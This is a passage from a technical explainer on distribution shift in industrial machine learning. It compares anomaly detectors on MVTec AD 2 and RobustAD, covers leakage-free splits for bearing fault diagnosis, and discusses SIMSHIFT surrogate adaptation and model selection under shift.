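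Real features contain hundreds of numbers and depend less on overall brightness, so such a complete reversal is unlikely, but false alarms do occur. *Robust Distribution Alignment for Industrial Anomaly Detection under Distribution Shift* (2025) shows that RD4AD, another detector trained on normal images, tends to mark the whole object or background as defective when brightness or contrast changes. RD4AD still located defects fairly accurately in blurred images.

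Scoring a product by its largest patch distance makes the problem worse, because one patch above the threshold is enough to reject it. If each of 256 patches had an independent 1% chance of exceeding the threshold, the detector would reject 92% of normal products. Neighbouring patches are not independent, so the actual rate would be lower, but a small change in the features can still cause many false alarms.

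### MVTec AD 2 and its scores

The German company MVTec published the field's standard benchmark, MVTec AD, in 2019, and the best detectors now get nearly perfect scores on it. *The MVTec AD 2 Dataset* (Heckler-Kram, Neudeck and colleagues, 2025) presents a harder successor, with more than 8,000 images of eight products: cans, fabric, fruit jelly, rice, sheet metal, vials, wall plugs and walnuts. Some products are transparent or reflective, some overlap, and some defects are extremely small.

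The training images show only normal products. A public test set covers every lighting condition and includes the correct answers. Two more test sets are hidden, and only MVTec's server can calculate scores for them. According to MVTec, one has the regular light of the training images, and the other shows the same scenes under varied light. This is a good design because the defects are identical in both sets, so any difference between the scores must come from the light. The difference slightly understates the effect of changing the light, because the varied set draws each image's light at random from the product's four to six conditions, which include the regular light.

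The main score is F1, which measures how well the marked pixels match the defects:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

Precision is the share of marked pixels that are defective, and recall is the share of defective pixels that the detector marks. If a defect covers 1,000 pixels and the detector marks 1,500, of which 600 are correct, precision is 40%, recall is 60% and F1, their harmonic mean, is 48%. MVTec's server pools all the pixels for each product to calculate F1, then averages the eight scores. F1 depends on the threshold for marking a pixel, which a plant also has to choose.

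The second score, AU-PRO, does not require choosing a single threshold. At every possible threshold, the software calculates the share of each defect that the detector marks, averaged over all defects, and the share of normal pixels it marks by mistake. AU-PRO is the area under the curve of the first share plotted against the second, up to a limit such as 5% of normal pixels marked by mistake, rescaled so that a perfect detector gets 100%.

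AU-PRO and F1 can differ widely. Suppose defects cover 0.1% of the pixels, and a detector marks all the defective pixels plus 1% of the normal ones. AU-PRO is then at least 80%, but precision is only 9% and F1 is 17%. PatchCore's mean F1 under regular light is 3.7%. *Reproducing INP-Former* (Liang and Osorio Rivera, 2026) quotes one set of published results in which its AU-PRO is 41.9%. PatchCore's distances therefore seem to contain much more information about defects than its F1 reflects, and a better threshold would probably recover some of it.

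### SuperADD step by step

SuperADD is an entry to VAND's *Visual Anomaly and Novelty Detection 2026 Challenge* (2026), which used MVTec AD 2 for its industrial track. It builds on an earlier entry, SuperAD, and is a memory-based detector like PatchCore. Roming, Lehnerer and colleagues (2026), in *SuperADD*, describe these steps:

1. Shrink each image to 62.5% of its width and height and normalise the pixel values. For training images, also multiply the normalised values by a random factor between 0.8 and 1.2 to imitate changes in light.
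2. Cut the image into overlapping squares of 640 × 640 pixels.
3. Compute features with DINOv3, a pretrained network with about 840 million parameters. Four of its layers each supply one feature for every block of 16 × 16 pixels.
4. Build a memory for each layer from seven eighths of the training images. For each feature, count how many of its 100 nearest neighbours are closer than the average distance, and keep the features with the lowest counts. This removes near-duplicates.
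5. Run the detector on the remaining eighth of the images. Take the distance that 95% of the values stay below, and multiply it by a constant of about 1.3 to 1.5 to get the threshold.
6. For a new image, average the distances from the four layers and mark everything above the threshold.
7. Join broken lines, such as a scratch that the detector found only in pieces, and fill holes in the marked areas.

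Step 4 tends to select unusual features, so if a defective product gets into the training set by mistake, the software will probably keep the defect's features and later accept similar defects.

The table compares SuperADD with PatchCore and with ISVL, the 2025 winner. Each cell gives F1 in per cent, first under the training light and then under mixed light.

| Product | SuperADD | ISVL | PatchCore |
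|---|---|---|---|
| Can | 11.6 / 0.4 | 17.0 / 9.2 | 0.3 / 0.1 |
| Wall plugs | 26.4 / 18.4 | 12.0 / 6.2 | 0.0 / 0.0 |
| Sheet metal | 55.7 / 55.5 | 69.7 / 69.7 | 1.8 / 1.1 |
| Vial | 64.4 / 63.5 | 44.0 / 42.1 | 2.3 / 2.2 |
| Fruit jelly | 68.0 / 67.8 | 68.1 / 67.8 | 8.7 / 8.2 |
| Walnuts | 70.9 / 68.8 | 68.3 / 67.7 | 1.2 / 1.3 |
| Rice | 73.8 / 74.3 | 66.3 / 66.9 | 3.8 / 4.2 |
| Fabric | 88.5 / 86.1 | 85.0 / 81.8 | 11.5 / 9.8 |
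| Mean | 57.42 / 54.35 | 53.81 / 51.43 | 3.7 / 3.4 |

SuperADD has the better mean, even though the 2026 rules required entrants to use the same architecture and settings for every product. Many successful entries in 2025 had tuned theirs for each product. But for a plant, the row for the product most like its own is a better guide than the mean. SuperADD nearly always misses the defects on cans under mixed light, and ISVL is 14 points better on sheet metal.

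Roming and colleagues say that some defects on the cans in the public test are barely visible to the human eye. SuperADD also often fails to detect thin scratches, missing parts such as a piece broken off a wall plug, and a single hair in fruit jelly. SuperADD changes so many parts of SuperAD at once that comparing the two (57.42% against 47.8% under the training light) does not show which change helped.

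### Hard defects and changed light

A low score under mixed light may not be caused by the light. SuperADD's mean score is 45.65 points below perfect under mixed light, but it is already 42.58 points below perfect under the training light. Hard defects, imprecise outlines and badly chosen thresholds must account for those 42.58 points. The change of light accounts for the other 3.07 points, or 7% of the shortfall.

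Most of the 3-point average loss comes from two products. Cans lose 11.2 points and wall plugs 8.1, while the other six products lose 0.9 on average. The 3-point figure could therefore reassure a manufacturer that inspects rice about changes in lighting, but it understates the loss for cans.

To compare detectors with very different scores, Heckler-Kram, Vaidya and colleagues (2025), in *From Benchmarks to Reality*, also report the relative loss, the drop in F1 divided by F1 under the training light. This is the table with SuperADD added:

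| Detector | Training light | Mixed light | Relative loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| ISVL | 53.81% | 51.43% | 4% |
| SuperADD | 57.42% | 54.35% | 5% |
| PatchCore | 3.7% | 3.4% | 8% |
| EfficientAD | 15.4% | 8.0% | 48% |
| MSFlow | 21.8% | 9.0% | 59% |

PatchCore loses a fairly small share of its score when the light varies, but it is so inaccurate that this hardly matters. MSFlow scores much higher than PatchCore under the training light but loses more than half of its score when the light varies. Better lighting control would help a plant that uses MSFlow but do little for one that uses PatchCore, which first needs a better threshold or better features.

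### RobustAD

Light is only one of the things that change in a factory. In *Robust AD*, Pemula, Zhang and Dabeer (2025) of Amazon argue that synthetic changes often fail to capture real variation, and they photograph three kinds of product under several real shifts. The *RobustAD Dataset* card describes the products:

- Circuit boards with scratches, melted solder or missing components. The shifts are the time of day, the camera's automatic white balance, rotation, position and shadows.
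- Metal car parts with dents, chips or pores. The shifts are light, position, rotation, distance from the camera and two new backgrounds.
- Piles of packets, in which the defect is usually a wrong number of packets. The shifts are light, a new background and box colour, position with rotation, distance and shadows.

The benchmark's own measure is the Average Relative Drop. "Relative" here means relative to the training conditions, and the published values are plain differences in points, not percentages. They fit the formula

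ARD = (1/K) Σ_k max(0, A_0 − A_k)

where A_0 is the AUROC under the training conditions, A_k the AUROC under shift k, and K the number of shifts. An improvement counts as zero. On the metal parts, for example, PatchCore improved under three shifts and lost 7.0, 13.1 and 4.4 points under the other three, so its average drop is 24.5/6, or 4.1 points.

The table gives PatchCore's AUROC and the average drop in points for four detectors. PaDiM compares each patch with normal patches at the same position in the image, and GNL is designed to cope with distribution shift.

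| Product | PatchCore, training conditions | PatchCore, worst shift | Drop, PatchCore | Drop, RD4AD | Drop, PaDiM | Drop, GNL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Metal parts | 87.9% | 74.9% | 4.1 | 8.6 | 17.4 | 8.4 |
| Packets | 100.0% | 51.2% | 26.3 | 24.6 | 39.7 | 24.5 |
| Circuit boards | 96.3% | 46.7% (shadows) | 28.7 | 40.3 | 69.9 | 72.1 |

PatchCore was almost perfect on packets but no better than guessing once the background and box had changed. The other three detectors also fell to about 50% under that shift. New backgrounds are at least easy to prevent, because a plant can usually control what lies under its products.

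When the metal parts moved within the image, PaDiM's AUROC fell from 85.7% to 63.3%, while PatchCore's stayed at about 89%. This difference fits how the detectors work, since PatchCore searches its whole memory for a match and so depends less on where in the image a patch appears.

Other results are harder to explain. On circuit boards, PaDiM's AUROC was 10% under changed light and 7% with automatic white balance, so a normal board nearly always scored higher than a defective one. If the light had only hidden the defects, AUROC would have been about 50%. The normal and defective boards probably also differed in some other way, such as the time of day they were photographed. If so, the largest drops partly reflect how the team collected the images. All four detectors also did better on metal parts under the changed light than under the original. A new condition can evidently make defects easier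 to see, but the Average Relative Drop does not show this because it counts gains as zero.

### Do synthetic changes predict real ones?

Baitieva and colleagues at Intel and the car-parts supplier Valeo tested the same eight detectors under synthetic and real changes. For the synthetic test, they altered each test image in three datasets, two of them from real production, with one or two random changes, such as noise, blur, a shadow, a rotation of up to 5° or a brightness factor between 0.5 and 1.5. For the real test, they used AeBAD, which contains photographs of aircraft engine blades taken with different backgrounds, lighting and camera angles. The table gives AUROC for five of the eight detectors.

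| Detector | Three datasets, unaltered | With synthetic changes | Engine blades, no shift | With real shifts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PatchCore | 91.6% | 74.4% | 71.9% | 70.3% |
| RD4AD | 90.7% | 48.6% | 80.7% | 77.0% |
| MMR | 91.2% | 65.2% | 84.8% | 81.8% |
| MSFlow | 87.9% | 53.6% | 62.2% | 50.7% |
| GLASS | 86.3% | 55.9% | 72.7% | 55.6% |

RD4AD lost 42 points under synthetic changes and less than 4 under real ones. A team that chose its detector by the synthetic test would have ranked RD4AD last of the eight, but it came second under the real shifts. Across all eight detectors, the rank correlation between synthetic and real losses is only about 0.4, which could easily be chance with so few detectors.

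The two tests use different products, so this does not prove that synthetic changes are harsher than real ones. Baitieva and colleagues found that the effect of the same synthetic changes varied widely between products, lowering PatchCore's score by 8 points on one dataset and 26 on another. The blades were also hard to inspect without any shift. MSFlow's score on them fell by only 11.5 points, but it had started just 12.2 points above guessing, so it ended barely better than guessing.

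The results also depend on whether images with different disturbances are tested together or separately. In the synthetic test, each image had its own random change, and AUROC compared normal and defective images across all of them. For the blades, the study reports the average over the three types of shift. Suppose a detector always scores a defective product 1 point higher than a normal one, and a heavy disturbance adds 5 points to any image's score. Its AUROC is 100% when disturbed and undisturbed images are tested separately. If half the images are disturbed and all are tested together, undisturbed defects score below disturbed normal products. These make up a quarter of the pairs, so AUROC falls to 75%. The mixed test is right for a line where the light changes from one product to the next, and the separate test suits a line where someone can reset the threshold after a change.

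Baitieva and colleagues also report a practical measure, the share of good parts that a detector passes when it misses 2% of the bad ones. With synthetic changes, PatchCore's share fell from 41% to 14%. On the engine blades it was only 12% even without any shift, so people would have had to check nearly nine in ten good blades.

Pemula and colleagues got the opposite result about severity. They measured the loss in area under the precision-recall curve, another score out of 100, from four synthetic changes to MVTec AD (brightness, contrast, blur and noise). PatchCore lost 0.9 points on average under these changes, compared with 3.4 on the metal parts, 26.9 on the circuit boards and 34.8 on the packets. Of the four detectors, GNL lost the least under the synthetic changes (0.6 points) and the most on the circuit boards (66.4 points).

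Synthetic changes harmed performance far more than real ones in one study and far less in the other, probably because the person who writes a synthetic test also chooses its severity. A brightness factor of 0.5 is harmful and a factor of 0.95 is not, but we can't infer much from either figure about next winter's daylight in a particular hall. A synthetic test can show that a detector is sensitive to shadows, but the size of the performance drop means little unless someone has measured how strong the shadows on the production line are.

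*Visual Prompting Meets Feature Reconstruction-Based Anomaly Detection with Dual-Teacher Supervision* (2026) tests a more elaborate synthetic change by replacing the backgrounds in MVTec AD with random textures. Scores fell by 1.7 to 16 points, and the ranking of the detectors sometimes changed. Like RobustAD, these results suggest that the background should be tested separately. *ShiftSplit-AD* includes a test that alters the normal images but not the defective ones. This isolates the disturbance's tendency to cause false alarms, but it is a worst case, because a detector that responds to the disturbance at all will confuse it with a defect.

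### Training on the benchmark's own disturbances

A detector can do well on a synthetic test because its training included the same changes. In the brightness example, the engineer could add copies of the normal images, brightened by 0 to 10, to the memory. The memory then covers values from 98 to 112, and the stronger lamp no longer causes false alarms. A test that adds 10 to normal images would give a perfect result. But a lamp that adds 20 produces values of 118 to 122, which are 6 to 10 above the extended memory, so the detector again flags all of the clean metal. The detector also still misses the scratch under the first stronger lamp, because its value of 100 matches the memory, and a test on normal images alone would not reveal this.

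It therefore helps to keep the changes used in a test out of training, as *NFAD* (2026) does with its synthetic corruptions. It also helps to train a control model without the matching augmentation, as Efe and Temizel did for their test of brightness and zoom.

Benchmarks with real photographs reduce this problem but do not remove it. The VAND challenge switched from synthetic changes to real lighting in 2025, and limited each account to two submissions a week so that teams could not tune their detectors on the hidden images. But the public test set of MVTec AD 2 contains every lighting condition, with the correct answers, so developers already know the lighting in the hidden sets even though the scenes are new to them. SuperAD went further and chose its threshold for each product from the answers to test images. SuperADD sets its thresholds from normal training images only, as a plant would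 have to before it has seen any defects.

SuperADD simulates changing light by multiplying pixel values after normalisation, which has already subtracted an average brightness. A factor of 1.2 therefore makes bright pixels brighter and dark pixels darker, whereas a longer exposure makes all of them brighter. If the software follows the description, this step mainly varies contrast, so SuperADD's good result under mixed light is less likely to come from training on the lighting changes the benchmark tests. However, its pretrained network may well have been trained on images with similar lighting.

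### Results for single lighting conditions

A plant can't tell from an average over mixed lighting which lamp is likely to cause problems. Liang and Osorio Rivera tried to find out using INP-Former, the basis for several of the best entries of 2025. INP-Former summarises the normal appearance of each test image in a few prototypes, without using a stored memory. It then rebuilds the image's features from those prototypes and marks whatever it cannot rebuild.

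With its usual six prototypes, its AUROC was 99.7% on MVTec AD and 63.4% on the public test set of MVTec AD 2. Most of that gap again comes from harder defects, since AUROC was only 68.2% on the images with regular light. Liang and Osorio Rivera then compared each lighting condition with the regular one, for versions with one and six prototypes. The table gives the average change in points, and the numbered shifts are other changes of light.

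| Condition | AUROC, one prototype | AUROC, six prototypes | AU-PRO, one prototype | AU-PRO, six prototypes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Overexposed | +0.7 | +1.1 | −0.3 | +0.5 |
| Underexposed | −2.6 | −4.0 | −3.1 | −4.7 |
| Shift 1 | −5.1 | −1.7 | −4.3 | −9.3 |
| Shift 2 | −0.2 | −0.2 | +0.5 | −3.4 |
| Shift 3 | −6.7 | −2.5 | −1.4 | −5.9 |
| Shift 4 (vials only) | +6.7 | +12.0 | −8.9 | −13.2 |

AUROC and AU-PRO often lead to different conclusions. Under shift 1, the version with six prototypes looks more robust by AUROC but less robust by AU-PRO. Under shift 4, both versions became better at telling defective vials from normal ones but worse at locating the defects.

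Much of the variation in these results may be noise. Each combination of product and light has 15 defective images and only 4 to 12 normal ones, and each version comes from a single training run. Fruit jelly has five normal images under regular light, so one unusual image can change its AUROC by up to 20 points. For cans, which have 12 normal images, underexposure lowered AUROC by 9 points with one prototype and raised it by 10 points with six. By a standard approximation, an AUROC near 60% from 12 normal and 15 defective images has a standard error of about 11 points, so neither change is good evidence of a real effect. The differences are somewhat more reliable than this error suggests, because the same scenes recur under each light.

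Averaging over eight products reduces the noise, but "shift 1" can mean a different change of light for each product. The underexposure result is the most believable because both scores fell for both versions. The hidden test sets also give firmer evidence about the number of prototypes. Mixed light lowered AU-PRO from 37.1% to 34.0% with one prototype and from 34.5% to 28.5% with six, although six is the better setting on MVTec AD.

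To measure an AUROC of about 90% with a standard error of 2 points, a plant would need roughly 130 normal and 130 defective images for each lighting condition. Few plants have that many defective parts. They can learn more from the ones they have by photographing the same parts under each lamp, as MVTec did, so that differences between parts do not obscure the effect of the light. The false alarm rate is easier to measure because it requires only normal parts. If about 300 normal parts are inspected under a new lamp without a false alarm, the rate is below 1% with 95% confidence, provided the parts are a fair sample of production.

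## Splitting data so that the test contains a real shift

Photographing products again under new lamps is expensive. A team can often test a model on a real shift with data it already has, by choosing carefully which part to hold back.

Suppose a plant has recorded ten bearings once each, five healthy and five faulty, and cut every recording into 100 windows. A random split puts 800 windows in the training set and 200 in the test set, so the test set has about 20 windows from each bearing. A model can learn to recognise the ten bearings, perhaps by the hum of their mountings, and memorise which five were faulty. It would classify every test window correctly without learning anything about faults, and it would have to guess on an eleventh bearing. Splitting by bearing prevents this leakage because it keeps all 100 windows from a bearing in the same set.

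This split also shows how little data the plant has. If the test set contains one sound and one faulty bearing, it has 200 windows but only two independent cases. Randomly guessing one label per bearing would get both right a quarter of the time. The team should therefore repeat the training with different test bearings. Five sound and five faulty bearings give 25 possible test pairs.

### Which claim each split supports

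The split should match the way the plant will use the model, as Vieira, Bauler and colleagues (2025), in *Towards a more realistic evaluation of machine learning models*, argue for bearings. The same reasoning applies to other equipment:

| Held back for testing | What a good score supports |
|---|---|
| Random windows | The model recognises recordings it has already partly seen |
| Whole recordings | It works on a new recording of the same parts |
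| One load or speed | It works on the same parts at that load or speed |
| Some bearings | It still works after someone replaces a bearing |
| One machine | It works on another machine of the same type |
| One site | It works in another plant, with different suppliers and staff |
| One batch of material | It works on another delivery |
| The latest months | A model trained before those months would have worked during them |

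A single held-out site gives only one example of a change of site, however many images it supplies. A split by time includes any drift between the training and test periods, but if the same bearings ran throughout, the model may still recognise them. A plant that wants to install a model on new machines next year should test it on machines outside the training set, using data recorded after the training data.

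The team has to split the data before it cuts overlapping windows, makes altered copies or computes the averages used for scaling. Many plants don't record which bearing was in which machine. In that case, Vieira and colleagues suggest splitting by sensor, preferably keeping neighbouring sensors together, since a sensor also picks up vibration from the bearing next to its own.

### Leakage in the standard bearing datasets

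Earlier studies found that accuracy fell from nearly 100% to between 40% and 60% when they switched to splitting the data by bearing. But that split also leaves fewer bearings for training, which lowers accuracy by itself. Vieira and colleagues removed this confounder by training a network once and changing only the test set. They used public data from the University of Ottawa, Paderborn University and Case Western Reserve University (CWRU). The table gives AUROC, averaged over the fault types, for networks with the frequency spectrum as input.

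| Test recordings | Ottawa | Paderborn | CWRU |
|---|---|---|---|
| New bearings | 90.2% | 61.3% | 64.3% |
| Training bearings in a new condition | 94.2% | 92.3% | 100.0% |
| Training bearings, repeat recording | – | 100.0% | – |
| Unused end of the training recordings | 100.0% | 100.0% | 100.0% |

The split in the last row is milder than a random split, which would take test windows from every part of a recording. In the Ottawa data, the "new condition" was a more severe fault, and only part of the test set came from training bearings, so the second row shows less inflation. Each Ottawa bearing was also recorded in both healthy and damaged states, so recognising the bearing does not reveal its condition.

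The fall on CWRU has more than one cause. Each faulty bearing in CWRU has a single fault size, so the new bearings also had faults of a new size. The networks had trained on only three recordings, one per fault type. Rosa, Braga and Silva (2024) point out in *Benchmarking deep learning models for bearing fault diagnosis using the CWRU dataset* that CWRU also contains only one set-up in which all the bearings are healthy, so any split of those recordings leaks information between the training and test data.

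Leakage can also lead a team to choose the wrong design. On new Paderborn bearings, networks scored 54% with the raw signal, 61% with its spectrum and 77% with the envelope spectrum, which brings out repeated impacts. On repeat recordings of the training bearings, all three scored between 98.6% and 100%, so that test could not show which input was best. In a simulation with 48 bearings, Vieira and colleagues calculated that no model could exceed 90.3% accuracy on unseen bearings. A logistic regression exceeded this limit when the test included its training bearings. On new bearings, a simple decision tree was more accurate than the logistic regression with four or more training bearings.

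Such tests are still common. Of 18 papers from 2025 that Vieira and colleagues examined, eight split the data at random, nine split it by condition and one did not explain its split. Seventeen reported scores of at least 97%. The sample is small, but earlier reviews found similar results. A few studies, including the original Paderborn paper with 98.3% accuracy, report strong results with apparently strict splits by bearing. Vieira and colleagues could not reproduce them, so it is unclear how hard the Paderborn data are.

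Their own best tuned network reached 79.6% on new Paderborn bearings, with a standard deviation of 13 points across 100 splits. Catching 90% of outer-ring faults would have meant false alarms on 60% of the signals without such a fault. Training on more bearings improved the scores on every dataset, even when the amount of training stayed the same. A plant should therefore save many different worn bearings instead of recording a few for longer.

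### The PHM Society benchmark

In 2026 the Prognostics and Health Management (PHM) Society published *Leakage-Safe, Reproducible Benchmarking for Vibration-Based Fault Diagnosis*, in which Knap, Jachymczyk and Lalik present a benchmark with six fixed tests. The benchmark never splits a recording between training and testing. Its scores are macro-F1, the average of the classes' F1 scores. If the classes are equally common, random guessing would score about 0.33 with three classes and 0.25 with four.

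| What changes in the test | Classes | Best classical model | Best neural network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Load (CWRU) | 4 | 0.994 | 1.000 |
| Sampling rate (CWRU) | 3 | 0.233 | 0.363 |
| Fault size (CWRU) | 3 | 0.401 | 0.512 |
| Operating condition (Paderborn) | 4 | 0.491 | 0.537 |
| Artificial to natural damage (Paderborn) | 3 | 0.634 | 0.637 |
| Bearings (Paderborn) | 4 | 0.355 | 0.326 |

Knap and colleagues conclude that a change of load is relatively mild. But CWRU contains the same bearings at every load, so the training and test data share bearings even when they share no recordings. Vieira and colleagues trained networks on just three recordings, and these also scored about 100% on this kind of test. The near-perfect result may therefore come mostly from recognizing the bearings. Shared bearings don't guarantee a high score, though. The Paderborn test of a new operating condition also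 shares bearings between training and test data, but its held-out condition is the only one with a lower speed, and the best score was 0.537.

The sampling-rate result probably reflects data preparation more than the behavior of bearings. The models were trained on signals with 12,000 samples per second and tested on signals with 48,000, and the software did not convert one rate to the other. A window of 2,048 samples covers 171 milliseconds at the first rate and 43 at the second, so every vibration in the test signals appears to have a quarter of its true frequency. Engineers who know both rates can resample the signals before passing them to the model.

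The test on new bearings is the most relevant to maintenance, but it uses only four bearings, one per class. Results in the other study varied a lot between splits, so a different four bearings could easily have produced a different score.

### Holding out a range of simulations

A surrogate, which approximates a slow simulation, can look good if the test settings lie among the training settings. *SIMSHIFT* (Setinek, Galletti and colleagues, 2026) tested surrogates outside their training range on four industrial tasks. For each task, experts named the most influential parameter, and the team divided its range into separate parts for training and testing. In rolling, for example, the training data might cover small reductions in thickness and the test data larger ones.

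The benchmark has easy, medium and hard versions of each shift. To check their difficulty, the team measured how easily a classifier could tell the simulation results in one range from those in the other. If the classifier's error rate is e, the usual form of this measure is

distance = 2(1 − 2e)

At medium difficulty, the distance was 1.765 for hot rolling, which corresponds to an error rate of about 6%. For the electric motor it was only 0.314, or an error rate of 42%, so the two ranges produced very similar results.

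Setinek and colleagues then tried unsupervised domain adaptation. The settings for new conditions cost nothing to write down, but each correct output requires a slow simulation. The method therefore trains on complete examples from the old range and on settings alone from the new one, and minimises

L_old + λ d(φ(x), φ(x′))

L_old is the usual error on the old range, φ turns settings into the network's internal features, and d measures how much the features of the old settings x differ from those of the new settings x′. λ sets the weight given to this difference. The table shows normalised errors at medium difficulty for the surrogate with the lowest error after adaptation.

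| Task | Simulations | Surrogate | Old range | New range | New range, adapted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hot rolling | 5,000 | GraphSAGE | 0.025 | 0.262 | 0.199 |
| Sheet metal forming | 4,000 | Transolver | 0.067 | 0.072 | 0.055 |
| Electric motor | 3,195 | Transolver | 0.059 | 0.057 | 0.043 |
| Heat sink | 512 | PointNet | 0.428 | 0.490 | 0.365 |

The shift multiplied the error by ten in hot rolling and barely changed it for the motor. The errors in physical units do not support the apparent reduction of about a quarter from adaptation in every task. Errors in stress and strain fell by only 5% for the motor, and errors in hot rolling fell by 3% to 14%, depending on the quantity. The heat sink's pressure error fell by 28%, but its temperature error rose from 12.9 to 14.2 degrees.

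The normalised averages were probably not calculated in the same way with and without adaptation. Adaptation barely changed the errors in velocity, temperature and pressure on the old range for GINO, another heat-sink surrogate, yet GINO's normalised error there fell from 0.318 to 0.237. The physical errors are therefore the better guide, and they suggest a modest benefit. In metal forming, the relative error in stress along the centre line, a measure that engineers use, rose from about 0.03 to 0.13 after adaptation.

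### Choosing a model without labels from the new conditions

Someone also has to choose λ, and the obvious way is to compare errors in the new range. Without correct outputs from that range, a team has to rely on a proxy. Setinek and colleagues compared three:

- Source validation picks the model with the lowest error on held-out examples from the old range.
- Importance-weighted validation gives more weight to old examples that resemble the new conditions.
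- Deep embedded validation also uses weights, but calculates them from the network's internal features.

Suppose 90% of the old validation examples have mild settings and an error of 0.02, and 10% have extreme settings and an error of 0.10. The ordinary average is 0.028. If the new conditions have the opposite mix, the weights are 1/9 and 9, and the weighted average is 0.092, a much better estimate of the error under the new conditions. But this method requires the old and new ranges of settings to overlap. In SIMSHIFT they are separate, so the correct weight for every old example is zero. The software still estimates positive weights, but the theory no longer guarantees that they help.

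The next table shows GraphSAGE's error in the new range of the hot rolling task, averaged over four training runs. Each row is an adaptation method with its own measure of the difference between features. The last column is a benchmark that uses the missing labels. Without adaptation, the error was 0.262.

| Adaptation method | Source validation | Importance-weighted | Deep embedded | Chosen with labels |
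|---|---|---|---|---|
| DANN | 0.555 | 0.509 | 0.885 | 0.195 |
| CMD | 1.031 | 0.294 | 1.934 | 0.209 |
| DARE-GRAM | 0.304 | 0.224 | 1.189 | 0.209 |
| Deep CORAL | 0.199 | 0.205 | 0.214 | 0.197 |

All these models had an error of 0.020 or 0.021 in the old range, so ordinary validation could hardly distinguish them. Eight of the 12 choices made without labels from the new range did worse than no adaptation. Deep CORAL was much safer, but a team would not know that without those labels. The adapted results in the earlier table also depend on them, because Setinek and colleagues picked the best pairing of method and proxy by its error in the new range.

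Across all 12 pairings of surrogate and adaptation method on hot rolling, the average error was 0.50 with importance weighting, 0.64 with source validation and 1.17 with deep embedded validation, compared with 0.36 when choosing with labels. The three surrogates without adaptation also averaged 0.50. On the electric motor, the error was 0.19 with source validation, 0.20 with importance weighting and 0.21 with deep embedded validation. Importance weighting therefore seems the best of the three proxies for a severe shift, but none is dependable.

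For a surrogate, a simple remedy is to run a few simulations in the new range, though the benchmark did not test this. Ten would probably be enough to tell an error of 0.2 from one of 1.9. A plant that diagnoses bearings can't produce new faults on demand, but it can hold out a second known condition for choosing the model.

*Wild-Tab* (Kolesnikov, 2023) tested this on ship power data, split by wind speed and time, and air temperature data, split by climate and time. The data had separate shifted sets for validation and testing. WILDS, a 2020 benchmark of natural shifts in images and text, also advised choosing a model on shifted validation data. The table shows the mean absolute error on the test data for networks trained in the ordinary way.

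| Data | Test conditions | Chosen on familiar data | Chosen on shifted data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ship power, simulated | Familiar | 798 kW | 875 kW |
| | Shifted | 1,022 kW | 932 kW |
| Ship power, recorded | Familiar | 619 kW | 996 kW |
| | Shifted | 2,253 kW | 1,576 kW |
| Air temperature | Familiar | 1.29 °C | 1.35 °C |
| | Shifted | 1.80 °C | 1.74 °C |

Choosing networks with shifted validation data reduced the error in shifted conditions every time, but increased it in familiar ones. On the recorded ship data, the shifted error fell by 30% and the familiar error rose by 61%. The shifted validation error was also a poor predictor of performance, as the chosen networks had an error of 628 kW on the shifted validation data and 1,576 kW on the shifted test data.

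### Do specialised methods beat ordinary training?

Kolesnikov compared ordinary training with nine methods designed for distribution shift, choosing every model on shifted validation data. The best specialised method's error on shifted data was 2% lower than that of ordinary training for the simulated ship data, 3% lower for the recorded ship data and 0.4% lower for the temperature data. The best method was different for each dataset, and group-robust training, which was best on the temperature data, was 13% worse than ordinary training on the recorded ship data. Because the best of the nine methods was picked after the test, such small improvements are weak evidence of any benefit.

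The other large comparison from that year, *Benchmarking Distribution Shift in Tabular Data with TableShift* (Gardner, Popović and Schmidt, 2023), covered 19 methods and 15 yes-or-no prediction tasks from areas such as health, finance and education. No method consistently beat the baselines, which included ordinary neural networks and tree models. Some robust methods narrowed the gap between accuracy on familiar and shifted data, but they also lowered accuracy on familiar data.

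The 2026 results from Setinek and colleagues are slightly more encouraging because adaptation could use the settings of the new conditions. Adaptation lowered most physical errors in hot rolling when labels were used to choose λ, but without labels the average result was no better than ordinary training. It therefore makes sense to start with ordinary training and adopt a specialised method only if it performs better on a held-out condition.

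### Does ordinary accuracy predict shifted accuracy?

Gardner and colleagues found a correlation of 0.81 between accuracy in familiar conditions and accuracy under shift. But this figure combines 15 tasks, some much easier than others. Suppose that on an easy task, model A scores 95% and model B 94% in familiar conditions, then 90% and 91% under shift. On a hard task, they score 70% and 69%, then 60% and 61%. The correlation over all four pairs of scores is nearly perfect, yet model A, which is better in familiar conditions, is worse under shift on both tasks. A plant therefore can't rely on a high correlation across tasks to choose a model for its own task.

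Comparisons within a task give mixed results. On Kolesnikov's recorded ship data, a network with a more elaborate input encoding had 12% lower error than the plain network on familiar data but 41% higher error on shifted data. In the bearing benchmark by Knap and colleagues, the two models with the lowest scores under a new load ranked first on new fault sizes and on new bearings. The result on new bearings means little, because every model performed close to chance there.

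Ordinary accuracy was a better guide to accuracy under shift in SIMSHIFT. In three of the four tasks, the surrogate with the lowest error in the old range also had the lowest error in the new one, before any adaptation. The exception was the heat sink, where PointNet had the highest error of the four surrogates in the old range and the lowest in the new one. Large differences between surrogates in the old range were more reliable guides than small ones. On the motor, Transolver's error was less than a third of PointNet's in the old range and less than a quarter of it in the new one. In hot rolling, GraphSAGE and Transolver had similar errors in the old range, 0.025 and 0.027, but their errors in the new range were 0.262 and 0.940.

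SensorFault-Bench found something similar for sensor faults, where choosing by clean error usually made results only a few per cent worse. A team can therefore use ordinary accuracy to discard clearly weak models, then choose among the close contenders by testing them on data from a held-out machine, batch or period.

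## Adapting a trained model to new conditions

A model that does badly on a held-out machine or batch may still be usable after adaptation, which means adjusting the trained model, or its inputs, to the new conditions. There are four main routes:

| Route | What changes | What it needs | When it runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Restore the input | The image or signal, before it reaches the model | A program that removes the disturbance | On every input |
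| Correct the features | The numbers a network computes from the image | Normal training images and software to alter them | Estimated once before release, applied to every input |
| Recalibrate | The features and the detector's stored reference | A few checked normal samples from the new conditions | Fitted once per batch or set-up, applied to every input |
| Update the weights | The network itself | Unlabelled data from the new conditions | Once, or continuously during use |

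The methods lower in the table rely more on data from the new conditions, so they can respond to changes that nobody foresaw, but they can also learn the wrong thing from that data.

### Cleaning the image first

The gas company Air Liquide uses cameras to count stock it keeps outdoors. It trained the counting model mainly on sunny daytime images, and the counts became less accurate at night and in bad weather. IRT SystemX's *Boosting AI model performance in adverse conditions* (2025) describes the remedy, an open-source library called NeuralDE (Neural Domain Extension). It removes raindrops, snowflakes and other visual noise from each image in real time, without changing the counting model. The counting error at night halved, accuracy rose above 98%, and Air Liquide now uses the library in production.

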